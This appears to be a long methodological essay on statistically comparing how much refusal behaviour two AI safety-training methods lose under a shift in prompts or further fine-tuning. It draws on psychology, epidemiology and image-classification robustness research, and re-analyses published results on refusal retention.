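The first bracket is the rise in f over the upper interval, from M to x_S, and the second is its rise over the lower interval, from y_H to m. Both intervals have positive width and they do not overlap, so an increasing function can rise more over the upper one, in which case X lost more, or more over the lower one, in which case Y lost more. It can also rise by the same amount over both, which makes the losses equal.

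The proof holds only when both methods' refusal rates fall. If X's rate falls from 99 to 95 percent while Y's rises from 80 to 85 percent, X has the higher rate on both sets, but on every scale X's loss is positive and Y's is negative.

A's top stretch, from 95 to 99.5 percent, is 4.5 points wide, and B's bottom stretch, from 84 to 90 percent, is 6 points wide. A scale therefore reverses the percentage-point ranking, and shows A losing more, if a point in the top stretch counts on average for more than 1.33 times as much as a point in the bottom stretch. On the log-odds scale it counts for almost six times as much. For C and D the threshold is 8, because D's top stretch is 5 points wide and C's bottom stretch is 40. The E scale reverses their ranking, with a ratio of 8.9, but the log-odds scale does not, with a ratio of 6.7.

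A scale that reverses a ranking may be far from any that people use, and the four in the table can disagree only in some ways. Their slopes are 1/p for ln p, 1 for p, 1/(p(1 − p)) for log-odds and 1/(1 − p) for −ln(1 − p). When all the rates are above 50 percent, the ratio of each slope to the one before it increases with p, so each scale gives more weight to the top stretch, relative to the bottom one, than the scale before it. For a method that is ahead on both sets, R is therefore the most lenient measure, followed by percentage points, log-odds and E. Probit comes between percentage points and log-odds.

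As a result, the ranking can change only once along the sequence. It changes between percentage points and log-odds for A and B, and between log-odds and E for C and D. Below 50 percent, percentage points and log-odds can swap places in the sequence, but R is still the most lenient measure and E the harshest. As a quick check, if the method that is ahead does better on E, it also does better on the other three measures. The same is true of the method that is behind if it does better on R.

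Whether two methods have equal losses also depends on the scale. Their losses can be equal on every scale only if the methods have identical rates on both sets or neither method's rate changes. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) give a related result about comparing changes over time in two groups of people. They asked when the groups' average outcomes would have moved in parallel, without any intervention, under every increasing transformation of the outcome. Essentially, it must be possible to divide the population into one part in which the intervention was as good as randomly assigned and another in which the distribution of outcomes was stable over time. Their transformations apply to each person's outcome rather than to a group's rate, but the two parts resemble the two cases above, in which the methods have the same rates or their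 rates don't change.

### Removable interactions in memory research

Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone measured refusal rates. They call it a problem of interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In safety testing, the factors are the training method and the prompt set, and they interact if changing the prompt set makes one method lose more than the other.

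Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment with two learning conditions and recall tests after 5 and 20 seconds. The first condition gives better recall at both times, and the second shows the larger drop. A researcher would probably report that people forget faster in the second condition. Loftus objected that forgetting is a loss of stored information, while the experiment measures the probability of a correct answer. He drew four curves that could relate stored information to that probability. For the same recall data, the second condition loses more information on two of the curves, the conditions lose the same amount on another, and the first condition loses more on the last.

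The other conclusions from that experiment still hold, because any increasing curve preserves the order of the conditions and the fact that memory declines, but the comparison of the declines is in doubt. Loftus concluded that such a comparison is independent of the scale only if the lines on a graph of the results cross or touch, with either factor on the horizontal axis. He gave no formal proof and invited readers to try examples. His condition is the rule above in graphical form. Putting the prompt sets on the axis shows whether the methods swap ranks, and putting the methods on the axis shows whether one of them lost refusals while the other gained them.

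The test also has an arithmetical version. A two-by-two experiment yields three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and *Buy three but get only two* argues that the smallest of the three can never be interpreted. For methods A and B, the average difference is 10.25 points between the methods and 5.25 between the prompt sets. The interaction, which is half the difference between the two methods' losses, is the smallest effect at 0.75.

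Partial knowledge of the curve can sometimes settle which method lost more. Loftus considered curves on which each further gain in memory adds less to the probability of a correct answer. The equivalent for refusals is a scale on which a percentage point counts for more the closer the rate is to the ceiling. On every such scale, a method that is ahead on both sets and has lost at least as many percentage points as its rival has lost more. If the method that is ahead has lost fewer points, the ranking is in doubt. Method A is in this position, which is common near a ceiling because the better method has little room to lead on the source set.

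Testing more conditions also helps. Loftus gives a made-up three-by-three table, which can stand for three methods tested on three prompt sets of increasing unfamiliarity. The first method refuses 90, 70 and 50 percent, the second 65, 50 and 45 percent, and the third 55, 35 and 10 percent. The methods keep the same rank order on every set, yet no increasing scale makes all three lose the same amounts from set to set. On such a scale, the other entries would force the first method's 50 percent on the last set to be higher than the third method's 55 percent on the first set. The table violates a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation, which a table of two methods by two prompt sets is too small to test.

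*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre journey, a driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while one who speeds up from 60 to 70 saves about 14. The gains are equal in speed but unequal in time, and neither scale is wrong. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some increasing change of scale can eliminate it, and nonremovable if none can.

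Their main example is about forgetting, with invented data. People study a list of words either once or five times and try to recall it after a few hours and again after two days. In the first version, recall falls by the same amount for both lists. Wagenmakers and colleagues then convert recall into units of stored information with an S-shaped curve:

probability of recall = 1 − exp(−(information / 50)⁶)

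On the new scale, the list people studied five times has lost more. In the second version, recall of the list studied once drops from near the ceiling to near the floor, while recall of the other list drops much less. The same curve makes these unequal losses equal.

Solving the formula for information gives 50 times the sixth root of −ln(1 − p), so this scale is a compressed form of the E scale. If refusal followed the same curve, which is purely hypothetical, method A would have lost 6.0 units and method B 2.1. A's loss would be less than three times B's, compared with almost five times on the E scale.

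Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceiling and floor effects as one symptom of a more general problem, the unknown and probably curved relation between what researchers measure and what they want to know. The ranking of two losses can depend on the scale even in the middle of the range, though researchers tend to watch for trouble near 0 and 100 percent. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept claims about the measurements themselves. "A lost 4.5 percentage points and B lost 6" is true whatever the relation is, but the inference that A's training generalizes better depends on it.

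Few psychologists seemed to know this. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors, a graph of a removable interaction, and only four identified it as one. Of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year's issues of *Psychology and Aging*, they could classify only four as nonremovable. None of 14 popular introductory textbooks mentioned the problem.

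Researchers still disagree about how to measure forgetting. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024) describe one group that learns eight items and another that learns four. Each group then forgets two items, which is 25 percent of what the first group learned and 50 percent of what the second learned. Choosing between counting items and taking percentages is the same as choosing between percentage points and R. Rivera-Lares and colleagues count items because a percentage depends on the starting level. Loftus preferred percentages, and each side can call the other's scale arbitrary.

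In their own experiment, Rivera-Lares and colleagues played people short music clips once or twice and tested their recognition immediately, an hour later and a day later. They found no sign that the number of hearings affected the rate of forgetting, whether they analysed log-odds, raw recognition rates or d′, a measure related to probit. The result depends less on the choice of scale because all three agree, but failing to detect a difference on three scales does not prove that there is none.

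Another approach avoids the vertical scale. Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, asked how long memory performance takes to fall from one given level to another, and found that it takes longer after more learning. Relabelling the levels does not change the time between them. A safety researcher could similarly ask how much further training it takes to lower a model's refusal rate from 95 to 90 percent. This requires measurements at several stages, and it does not work for an all-or-nothing change, such as a switch from English to Kannada.

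Berrington de González and Cox think it goes too far to trust only the differences that hold on every scale, because such differences are rare and researchers would overlook important ones that hold on only some scales. They discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure would be 221 if the effects multiplied and 30.9 if the extra risks added up. The data were clearly inconsistent with multiplication but not with addition. The researchers wanted to know whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking, which is a question about numbers of cases, so the additive scale was enough.

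### A published comparison that depends on the scale

The same kind of reversal appears in results on how well safety training lasts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suspected that models easily learn stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" and just as easily lose them. They propose NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets), which instead trains a model on responses that explain why a request is harmful and redirect the conversation.

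They trained each base model on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe responses. They then tested it on the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench, a standard test set. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate is the share scoring 3 or more. Next they trained the model on another 10,000 harmless instructions and repeated the test. The shift here is further fine-tuning, not a new kind of prompt, so p_S is the harmful rate before the extra training and p_H is the rate after it.

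The harmful rates in the table are averages over three training runs. The other columns are calculated from these averages, using one minus the harmful rate as the refusal rate. "Original" means training on the unedited responses of an existing instruction-following model, and "Hard" means training on stock refusals. "Hard-deep" combines stock refusals with a technique meant to make safety training affect more than the first few words of a response.

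| Safety data and model | Method | Harmful before | Harmful after | Points lost | R | E | Log-odds loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, Mistral | NEST | 10.54% | 70.10% | 59.6 | 0.334 | 6.65 | 2.99 |
| SorryBench, Mistral | Original | 18.34% | 73.20% | 54.9 | 0.328 | 3.99 | 2.50 |
| BeaverTails, Llama | NEST | 35.07% | 60.61% | 25.5 | 0.607 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| BeaverTails, Llama | Original | 37.74% | 68.70% | 31.0 | 0.503 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
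| Do-Not-Answer, Qwen | Hard | 49.26% | 74.83% | 25.6 | 0.496 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| Do-Not-Answer, Qwen | Hard-deep | 64.79% | 76.35% | 11.6 | 0.672 | 1.18 | 0.56 |

With Mistral, R slightly favours NEST, and the other three measures favour Original. NEST was safer both before and after the extra training, so some change of scale must reverse their ranking. The gap between them was 7.8 points before the training (81.66 to 89.46 percent) and 3.1 points after it (26.80 to 29.90 percent). A scale can favour NEST only if points near the bottom count at least about two and a half times as much as points near the top, and R is the only one of the four that gives them that much weight.

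NEST's advantage in R is too small to mean anything. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 2.07 points over the three runs for NEST's later harmful rate and 2.50 points for Original's. A change of 2.07 points in NEST's later rate would move its R by 0.023, nearly four times the gap of 0.006 between the methods. The gap in E is more robust. NEST's earlier harmful rate has a spread of 1.80 points, and raising the rate by that much would still leave NEST's E at 5.7, well above Original's 3.99.

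Zhang and colleagues conclude that NEST improves both immediate safety and its retention. In the Mistral averages, NEST had the lower harmful rate at both stages, which supports the claim about safety. The claim about retention is less secure for this pair, because even the average harmfulness score, which they use to study retention, rose more for NEST (by 2.28) than for Original (by 2.12).

The BeaverTails results are much clearer. NEST again had the lower harmful rate at both stages, and it retained more on all four scales. E is the scale least favourable to a method with the lower harmful rate at both stages, so NEST's lead on E implies a lead on the other three.

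In the Qwen results, by contrast, Hard-deep retained more than Hard on every scale in the table, although it was less safe at both stages. It had less safety to lose, because it gave harmful responses to almost two-thirds of the prompts even before the extra training. A scale would favour Hard only if it gave each point between 23.65 and 25.17 percent refusal more than ten times the weight of each point between 35.21 and 50.74 percent, and nobody has proposed such a scale. Anyone choosing between the two models for safety would still prefer Hard, although its harmful rate after the extra training is only 1.5 points lower.

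Zhang and colleagues also compared NEST with a baseline under direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The harmful rate of the Vicuna model rose from 7.56 to 48.53 percent with the baseline and from 3.53 to 45.83 percent with NEST. The recalculated R is 0.557 for the baseline and 0.562 for NEST, which again favours NEST by a negligible amount. E is 6.4 for the baseline and 13.0 for NEST, so it favours the baseline, as do percentage points and log-odds.

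With Mistral, the methods swapped ranks. The baseline's harmful rate rose from 0.06 to 75.40 percent and NEST's from 0.19 to 71.28 percent, so the baseline lost more on every scale. But over three runs of 520 prompts, those starting rates correspond to one harmful response for the baseline and three for NEST, which is very little evidence for a swap. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable", meaning that two conditions are so close to equal that the data cannot establish which is ahead. They warn that results near a ceiling often look this way because the test is too easy to detect a small difference. If those starting counts had been reversed, E would be about 390 for the baseline and 1,110 for NEST, and the baseline would rank better on the E scale. It would still have lost 4 percentage points more than NEST.

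## Which scale stays constant when methods start from different refusal rates

A scale would have a good claim to be the right one if it always gave two methods the same loss when a change of prompts affected both in the same way. Any difference between their losses would then come from the methods and not from their starting refusal rates. Whether a scale does this depends on how the change of prompts, or shift, turns refusals into failures. Under each of the three simple models below, the loss is constant on a different scale.

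### Three models of a shift

In the random-loss model, the shift defeats each refusal independently with probability d. A bad translation might come close to this if it hid the signs of harm in a random 5 percent of the prompts, whichever model was reading them. Every method then keeps the same share of its refusals:

p_H = (1 − d) × p_S, so R = 1 − d

Methods A and B fail on 0.5 and 10 percent of source prompts. When d is 5 percent, their failure rates rise to about 5.5 and 14.5 percent, and R is 0.95 for both. Their log-odds losses are 2.44 and 0.42. An evaluator who used log-odds would conclude that A, the safer method, generalizes far worse, although the shift removed the same fraction of each method's refusals.

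The multiplied-failures model makes E constant. Suppose that models fail only on role-play prompts, which make up 10 percent of the source set and 50 percent of the held-out set, and that each method copes with role-play equally well in both sets. Every method's failure rate then rises fivefold:

e_H = k × e_S, so E = k

If a method fails on one role-play prompt in 20, its failure rate rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. If it fails on all of them, the rate rises from 10 to 50 percent. E is 5 in both cases, while R is 0.98 in the first and 0.56 in the second. A failure rate of 25 percent cannot rise fivefold, so the formula has a limit. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis* notes that analysts who use ratios of probabilities have to impose this limit explicitly, while those who use odds ratios do not.

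In the weakened-tendency model, a model refuses when a hidden tendency to refuse exceeds a threshold. The tendency varies from one response to the next along a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped like the normal curve but has heavier tails, and the shift lowers it by a fixed amount c. The log-odds then fall by the same amount for every method:

ln(p_H / e_H) = ln(p_S / e_S) − c

With c at 1.5, the failure rates rise to 2.2 and 33 percent, and R is 0.98 and 0.74. A normal curve would make the probit loss constant instead. The teaching note *Relative rates and odds ratios* similarly explains why an odds ratio can be stable, and adds that this explanation fails if the tendency varies more in one group than in the other. For refusals, a method with a more variable tendency would show a smaller log-odds loss from the same push.

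| Constructed example | Failure from 0.5% | Failure from 10% | R | E | Log-odds loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss, d = 5% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 0.95 and 0.95 | 10.95 and 1.45 | 2.44 and 0.42 |
| Multiplied failures, k = 5 | 2.5% | 50% | 0.98 and 0.56 | 5 and 5 | 1.63 and 2.20 |
| Weakened tendency, c = 1.5 | 2.2% | 33.2% | 0.98 and 0.74 | 4.4 and 3.3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Whether method A or method B generalizes better also depends on the choice of model. B's failure rate rose from 10 to 16 percent. If A had generalized as well as B, its failure rate would have risen from 0.5 percent to 7.1 percent under random loss, 0.8 percent under multiplied failures, or 0.9 percent under weakened tendency. A's held-out failure rate is 5 percent, so A generalized somewhat better than B under random loss and much worse under the other two models.

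### Counting the living or the dead

Doctors face the same problem when they apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from the participants' risk. In *Count the living or the dead?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Modrák (2023) imagines a drug that raised the rate of blood clots from 1 to 2 percent in a trial, and a doctor considering it for a patient who already has a 5 percent risk. If the ratio of clot rates is the same for this patient as in the trial, the drug raises the risk to 10 percent. If the ratio of clot-free rates is the same, the risk rises to 6 percent, and if the odds ratio is the same, it rises to 9.6 percent. A doctor might well prescribe the drug if the risk were 6 percent but not if it were 10 percent.

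Sheps asked in 1958 whether to count the living or the dead, and answered that the denominator should be the number of people whom the treatment or exposure could have affected. As Huitfeldt explains, a polio vaccine can only help people who would otherwise catch polio, so the natural measure is the percentage decrease in cases. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so the natural measure is the percentage decrease in survivors. If the vaccine never causes polio and smoking never saves a life, the first measure is the share of would-be polio cases that the vaccine prevented, and the second is the share of would-be survivors whom smoking killed.

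Russian roulette is a pure example of the random-loss model. In *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) imagine a trial in which some people play one round and everyone is followed for 28 days. Players can also die of other causes, but five-sixths of those who would otherwise have lived survive the revolver, however ill the group was to begin with. In a constructed example with two groups, 6 percent of one and 40 percent of the other would have died anyway. With the revolver, deaths rise to 21.7 and 50 percent. That is a 3.6-fold increase in the healthier group and a 1.25-fold increase in the sicker one, although the revolver was equally dangerous to both. Only the survival ratio, the counterpart of R, is the same in both groups, at five-sixths.

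Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, used causal models to work out when Sheps's measure should be the same in different groups of patients. In Huitfeldt's version, each patient may carry a hidden "switch", such as a genetic variant that causes an allergic reaction to the drug. The survival ratio is then the same in any two groups where the switch is equally common, provided the drug never prevents the outcome and the switch is unrelated to a patient's other risks.

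Modrák illustrates this with a Covid vaccine associated with 3.2 times the usual rate of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. For someone whose risk is already 1 percent, the risk after vaccination would be 3.2 percent if the risk ratio is constant and 1.0027 percent if the survival ratio is constant. The smaller figure is more plausible if the vaccine acts through rare conditions largely unrelated to the usual causes of myocarditis. Modrák considers the assumptions strong but thinks they may hold approximately in cases like this one.

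A shift that breaks refusals is a harmful intervention in Sheps's sense. It can only do damage on prompts that the model would otherwise have refused, so under her rule it should be measured by R. Safety training is a beneficial intervention that acts on failures, so under the same rule it should be measured by the share of failures it eliminates. This is an argument against gain retention, G, which compares increases in refusals. In the earlier constructed example, where G was 160 percent, training removed five-sixths of source failures and two-fifths of held-out failures, and Sheps's rule would have us compare those two shares instead.

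However, R stays constant only under demanding conditions. The shift must never turn a failure into a refusal, or R could rise above 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had an R above 1 in all six languages that Anthropic compared with English, so random loss of refusals cannot fully explain those results. The shift must also be able to break the same share of refusals for strong and weak methods. That is doubtful, because a method that already fails on 10 percent of source prompts probably refuses many of the others only narrowly.

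Huitfeldt also asks why switches that respond to a drug should be more common than switches that respond to its absence. He suggests that the first kind had no effect on our ancestors, who didn't have the drug, so natural selection could not remove it. Something loosely similar may happen in safety training. A weakness that appears only on held-out prompts causes no failures during training, so training provides no signal to correct it. If such weaknesses were equally common in every method and unrelated to its other failures, R would be constant.

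### The case for odds ratios

Log-odds are attractive because it makes no difference whether an evaluator counts refusals or failures. Cummings (2009), in *The relative merits of risk ratios and odds ratios*, points out that the odds ratio for an outcome is the inverse of the odds ratio for its opposite. Ratios of probabilities lack this symmetry, so a researcher may need to give one for each outcome, such as R for refusals and E for failures. An odds ratio also never predicts a rate above 100 percent.

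Doi and colleagues (2022), in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, want odds ratios to replace risk ratios in clinical research because they believe that an odds ratio measured at one level of risk also applies at another. For refusals, this would mean that a shift lowers every method's log-odds of refusal by the same amount, whatever its source refusal rate.

But symmetry does not make a measure stable. Percentage points and probit are as symmetrical as log-odds, since counting failures instead of refusals only changes the sign of the loss. Yet a shift that lowers two methods' refusal rates by the same log-odds will generally lower them by different numbers of percentage points. The random-loss model treats every method alike and still gives log-odds losses of 2.44 and 0.42. The limit of 100 percent is also not a problem for R when a shift only removes refusals, because multiplying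 a refusal rate by a number between 0 and 1 always gives a valid rate.

Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, say the argument that odds ratios are stable is circular, because its supporters assume a model with a constant odds ratio and then show that the odds ratio is constant in it. They also examined 20,198 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews, each pooling several trials of a treatment. Neither the odds ratio nor the risk ratio was stable everywhere, and how strongly each varied with patients' initial risk differed between settings. In some of the meta-analyses, the risk ratio was stable and the odds ratio was not. They therefore recommend reporting how an effect varies with the initial risk instead of assuming that it doesn't.

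One such stable risk ratio comes from trials of drugs for high blood pressure. In figures that Colnet and colleagues recalculated, treatment reduced the five-year risk of stroke by 40 percent, both in patients with a 20 percent risk and in those with a 1.5 percent risk. Sheps would also have counted strokes here, because the treatment is beneficial. The odds ratios were fairly close too, at 0.55 and 0.60, but the absolute reductions were 8 and 0.6 percentage points.

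Colnet and colleagues also prove that, for any of the usual measures, there is a model in which that measure captures the effect of the treatment separately from the patient's initial risk. We therefore cannot determine which scale is right for refusals from mathematics alone.

### Plotting held-out rates against source rates

If enough methods have gone through the same shift, an evaluator can test which scale stays constant by plotting each method's source failure rate on the horizontal axis and its held-out failure rate on the vertical axis. Random loss predicts a straight line that starts at d, because even a method with no source failures loses some refusals to the shift. Multiplied failures predict a straight line that starts at zero and flattens out at 100 percent. Weakened tendency predicts a curve that becomes a straight line parallel to the diagonal when both axes are in log-odds.

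With the same constructed values of d, k and c, a method that fails on 0.01 percent of source prompts would fail on 5 percent of held-out prompts under random loss, but on only about 0.05 percent under weakened tendency or multiplied failures. A method that fails on 20 percent of source prompts would fail on 24 percent of held-out prompts under random loss, 53 percent under weakened tendency and 100 percent under multiplied failures. Very safe methods are therefore the best test of random loss, and the best way to distinguish the other two models is to use weak methods.

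Medical researchers draw the same kind of plot, with patients' risk under treatment against their risk without it. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, note that a constant risk ratio gives a straight line and a constant odds ratio gives a curve. They considered both choices purely empirical and proposed a different curve, in which patients at moderate risk benefit most.

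Two methods are not enough for such a test. In Zhang and colleagues' results on further fine-tuning, the two methods trained on Mistral had almost the same R despite quite different source failure rates. Random loss would produce this if the fine-tuning destroyed about two-thirds of each method's refusals. With Llama, E was nearly constant instead. Either match could be a coincidence, because one method may be more robust and its advantage may happen to cancel the effect of its different starting rate.

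Research on image recognition has produced plots with far more points. The rate there is accuracy, the share of images a model labels correctly, and the held-out images come from a different source than the training images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) begins with a pair of models much like A and B. One falls from 80 to 75 percent accuracy and the other from 90 to 76 percent. The second model is more accurate on both sets but loses almost three times as many percentage points.

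They solved this by estimating how accurate an ordinary model with the same source accuracy would be on the held-out images. They fitted a straight line on log-odds axes to 78 standard models, which were trained on the ImageNet photo collection without any effort to make them robust. A model's effective robustness is its held-out accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts. The line fitted the standard models almost perfectly on a new set of photos collected in the same way as the originals.

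This approach doesn't require any of the four losses in the previous section to be constant. The line can have any slope, or the evaluator can fit a curve. A model also stays above or below the expected rate under any increasing change of scale, although the size of the gap does not stay the same. An evaluator comparing A and B could therefore check whether each refuses more held-out prompts than is usual for methods with its source refusal rate. The answer depends on which methods count as usual, and it is no more reliable than the fit near 99.5 percent, where data may be scarce.

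A model can have high effective robustness and still not be useful. On frames from videos, models trained to resist deliberately altered images were on average 6.7 percentage points above the line. But this training also lowered their source accuracy, and in one common type of network it reduced accuracy on the video frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a second measure, the change in held-out accuracy. A safety method that weakened refusals everywhere could likewise score high on effective robustness.

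### Straight lines and constant losses

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this work to more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of image. They used probit axes and found that both probit and log-odds gave much straighter lines than plain percentages. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the line explained 99.5 percent of the variation in results on a newer version of the set. The corresponding figure was 98.4 percent for satellite images taken in later years than the training images.

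Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, therefore also fell on the line. This suggests that a developer studying refusals can easily get more points by testing the checkpoints of a single safety-training run on both prompt sets.

These results support a constant loss in log-odds or probits only if the straight line is parallel to the diagonal, and in general it is not. Miller and colleagues explain why with a simplified theory in which two classes of images form overlapping normal distributions. The shift can move the distributions closer together and change their spread, which multiplies every model's probit accuracy by roughly the same number, 0.7 in one of their simulations.

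In another constructed example, two methods refuse 99.5 and 90 percent of source prompts. A slope of 0.7 would give them held-out failure rates of 3.6 and 18.5 percent. Their probit losses are 0.77 and 0.38, so the safer method appears to lose twice as much, although both are exactly on the line and neither generalizes better than expected. Effective robustness is correctly zero for both.

The pattern also fails in some cases. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. The line explained only 44 percent of the variation, compared with 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical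 structure as the images.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reported a similar linear pattern in how often pairs of neural networks agree, which an evaluator can measure without correct labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the pattern in accuracy, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower held-out accuracy.

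Two of the exceptions matter especially for safety tests. In the theory of Miller and colleagues, the line depends on a shift chosen without regard to the models being tested. An adversary who knows the models can choose a shift that makes the relationship far from linear, and jailbreaks come from people who are trying to defeat particular models. Filtering a test set against an existing model has a similar effect. Taori and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, which contains only photos that the network ResNet-50 had labelled wrongly. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photos did hardly better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photos came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

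The plot therefore has a sharp bend, or "knee", at the accuracy of the model used for filtering. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and fixed jailbreak set have a selection bias against earlier models, so they could produce the same bend and make newer models appear to generalize better than they do.

### Many shifts at once

Most safety evaluations involve more than one change of prompt, and a table with many models and many conditions allows a stronger test than a single pair of sets. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a table, although it is not about refusals. It tests whether a model helps with needs that the user has implied but not stated. In one example, a user who has finished planning an event mentions loading the car, and a good response suggests packing in reverse order of installation. The benchmark simulates users with 24 communication styles that vary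 in traits such as wordiness and aggressiveness.

Harfi and colleagues converted the pass rates of 16 models to log-odds, separately for each style. They measured the difficulty of a style by its log-odds averaged over all the models, then fitted a line for each model:

log-odds of passing = a + b × average log-odds for the style

The intercept a reflects the model's general ability, and the slope b reflects its sensitivity to harder styles. If every slope were 1, a harder style would lower every model's log-odds by the same amount, as in the weakened-tendency model. Harfi and colleagues describe the lines as approximately parallel overall and for two of the benchmark's three kinds of test. The standard deviation of the slopes was at most 0.27 in these cases and 0.36 for the third kind.

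That gives some support for a shared log-odds axis, but only weak support for treating the loss as constant. The slopes average 1 almost automatically, because the difficulty axis is an average of the models' log-odds. Their standard deviation is 0.27, so a model with a slope one standard deviation above the average loses about 1.7 times as much from a harder style as a model one standard deviation below it.

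The slopes can also measure how well a model generalizes. In the hardest kind of test, where the user has signalled that the task is finished, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 37.2 percent, and a slope of 0.84. Several of its strongest competitors, including Claude Opus 4.7, had slopes above 1.2. Harfi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5's lead holds for easy and difficult users alike, while much of its rivals' success comes from the easy ones. If a refusal method had a low slope, its refusal rate would fall less than other methods' as prompts became harder to recognize as harmful, and the evaluator would learn this from many shifts instead of one.

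But floor effects can distort these slopes. The hardest kind of test has 191 scored responses per model, or about eight for each style, and one model passed only 1 percent of them. Harfi and colleagues smoothed the rates so that a style with no passes would not have log-odds of minus infinity. Smoothing also limits how low the log-odds can go, so a very weak model can have a flat line just because its pass rate is close to zero with every style. GPT-5.5's slope is more informative because its pass rate is well above the floor.

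### Averages over easy and hard prompts

Log-odds have another problem even if the weakened-tendency model is correct. A refusal rate averages over prompts, and some prompts are much more likely than others to make a model fail. In a constructed example, a model has a 1 percent chance of failing on each prompt in a set, and a shift lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 for every prompt. The failure rate rises to 6.9 percent, and the log-odds of the average refusal rate also fall by the full 2.

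A second set also has a failure rate of 1 percent, but the model always fails on one prompt in a hundred and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each of the others. The same shift raises those small chances to about seven in a million and has no effect on the prompts that already always fail. The overall failure rate stays at 1.00 percent to two decimal places, and the log-odds loss calculated from the average is less than 0.001. Most real sets would be somewhere in between. If nine-tenths of the prompts had a 0.1 percent chance of failure and the rest had a 9.1 percent chance, the average would rise from 1 to 4.9 percent, a log-odds loss of 1.63.

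Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. Colnet and colleagues illustrate it with a made-up drug trial, and the same numbers work for prompts. If failures rise from 20 to 60 in a group of 100 hard prompts and from 6 to 35 in a group of 1,000 easy ones, the odds of failure grow sixfold in each group. In the combined set, failures rise from 26 to 95 out of 1,100, and the odds grow only 3.9-fold.

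R and E don't have this problem. If the shift defeats every refusal with the same probability d, R is 1 − d for any mixture of prompts. Similarly, if the shift multiplies every prompt's chance of failure by k, E is k. Cummings considers this the main advantage of risk ratios, and symmetry the main advantage of odds ratios. This property makes R and E easier to interpret as averages, but it does not show that either stays constant for real shifts.

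Under some conditions, mixed difficulty only shrinks the loss by a fixed proportion. This happens on the probit scale if the difficulty of the prompts follows a normal curve. Let c be the probit loss on each prompt and τ the standard deviation of the difficulty on the same scale. The loss calculated from the average rates is then

c / √(1 + τ²)

whatever the source refusal rate. With τ at 2, a loss of 1 on every prompt appears as 0.45 in the average. Two methods can still be compared if τ is the same for both, but safety training could easily change it. A method that fixed most weaknesses completely and left a few untouched would have more widely spread chances of failure than one that improved every prompt a little.

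Near the ceiling, such a difference can determine the result of the comparison. Suppose two methods each fail on 1 percent of source prompts, one because it always fails on a few prompts and the other because it has a small chance of failing on every prompt. After the shift of 2 in the example above, the first fails on 1.0 percent and the second on 6.9 percent. Since their source rates are equal, the second method lost more on every scale. Its refusal rate did fall more, but the shift weakened the tendency to refuse by the same amount in both methods.

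No transformation of the two averages can reveal this, because both methods start from the same number. An evaluator would have to sample several responses to each prompt and check whether the source failures come from the same prompts every time.

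## Sampling error and zero counts

The constructed examples so far treat each count as a model's true rate. In a real test, the prompts are a sample of those the evaluator might have used, and a model may answer the same prompt differently between runs, so measured rates vary by chance. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value if the evaluator repeated the test many times.

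The errors of ratios are lopsided, so statisticians usually work with logarithms. Let F be the number of failures in a set and N the number of prompts. If the source and held-out prompts are independent samples, the approximate standard errors (SE) are

SE of ln R = √(1/(N_S − F_S) − 1/N_S + 1/(N_H − F_H) − 1/N_H)

SE of ln E = √(1/F_S − 1/N_S + 1/F_H − 1/N_H)

SE of the log odds ratio = √(1/F_S + 1/(N_S − F_S) + 1/F_H + 1/(N_H − F_H))

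To calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, we take the values 1.96 standard errors below and above the logarithm of the measured ratio and convert them back to ratios. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true ratio in about 95 percent of repeated tests.

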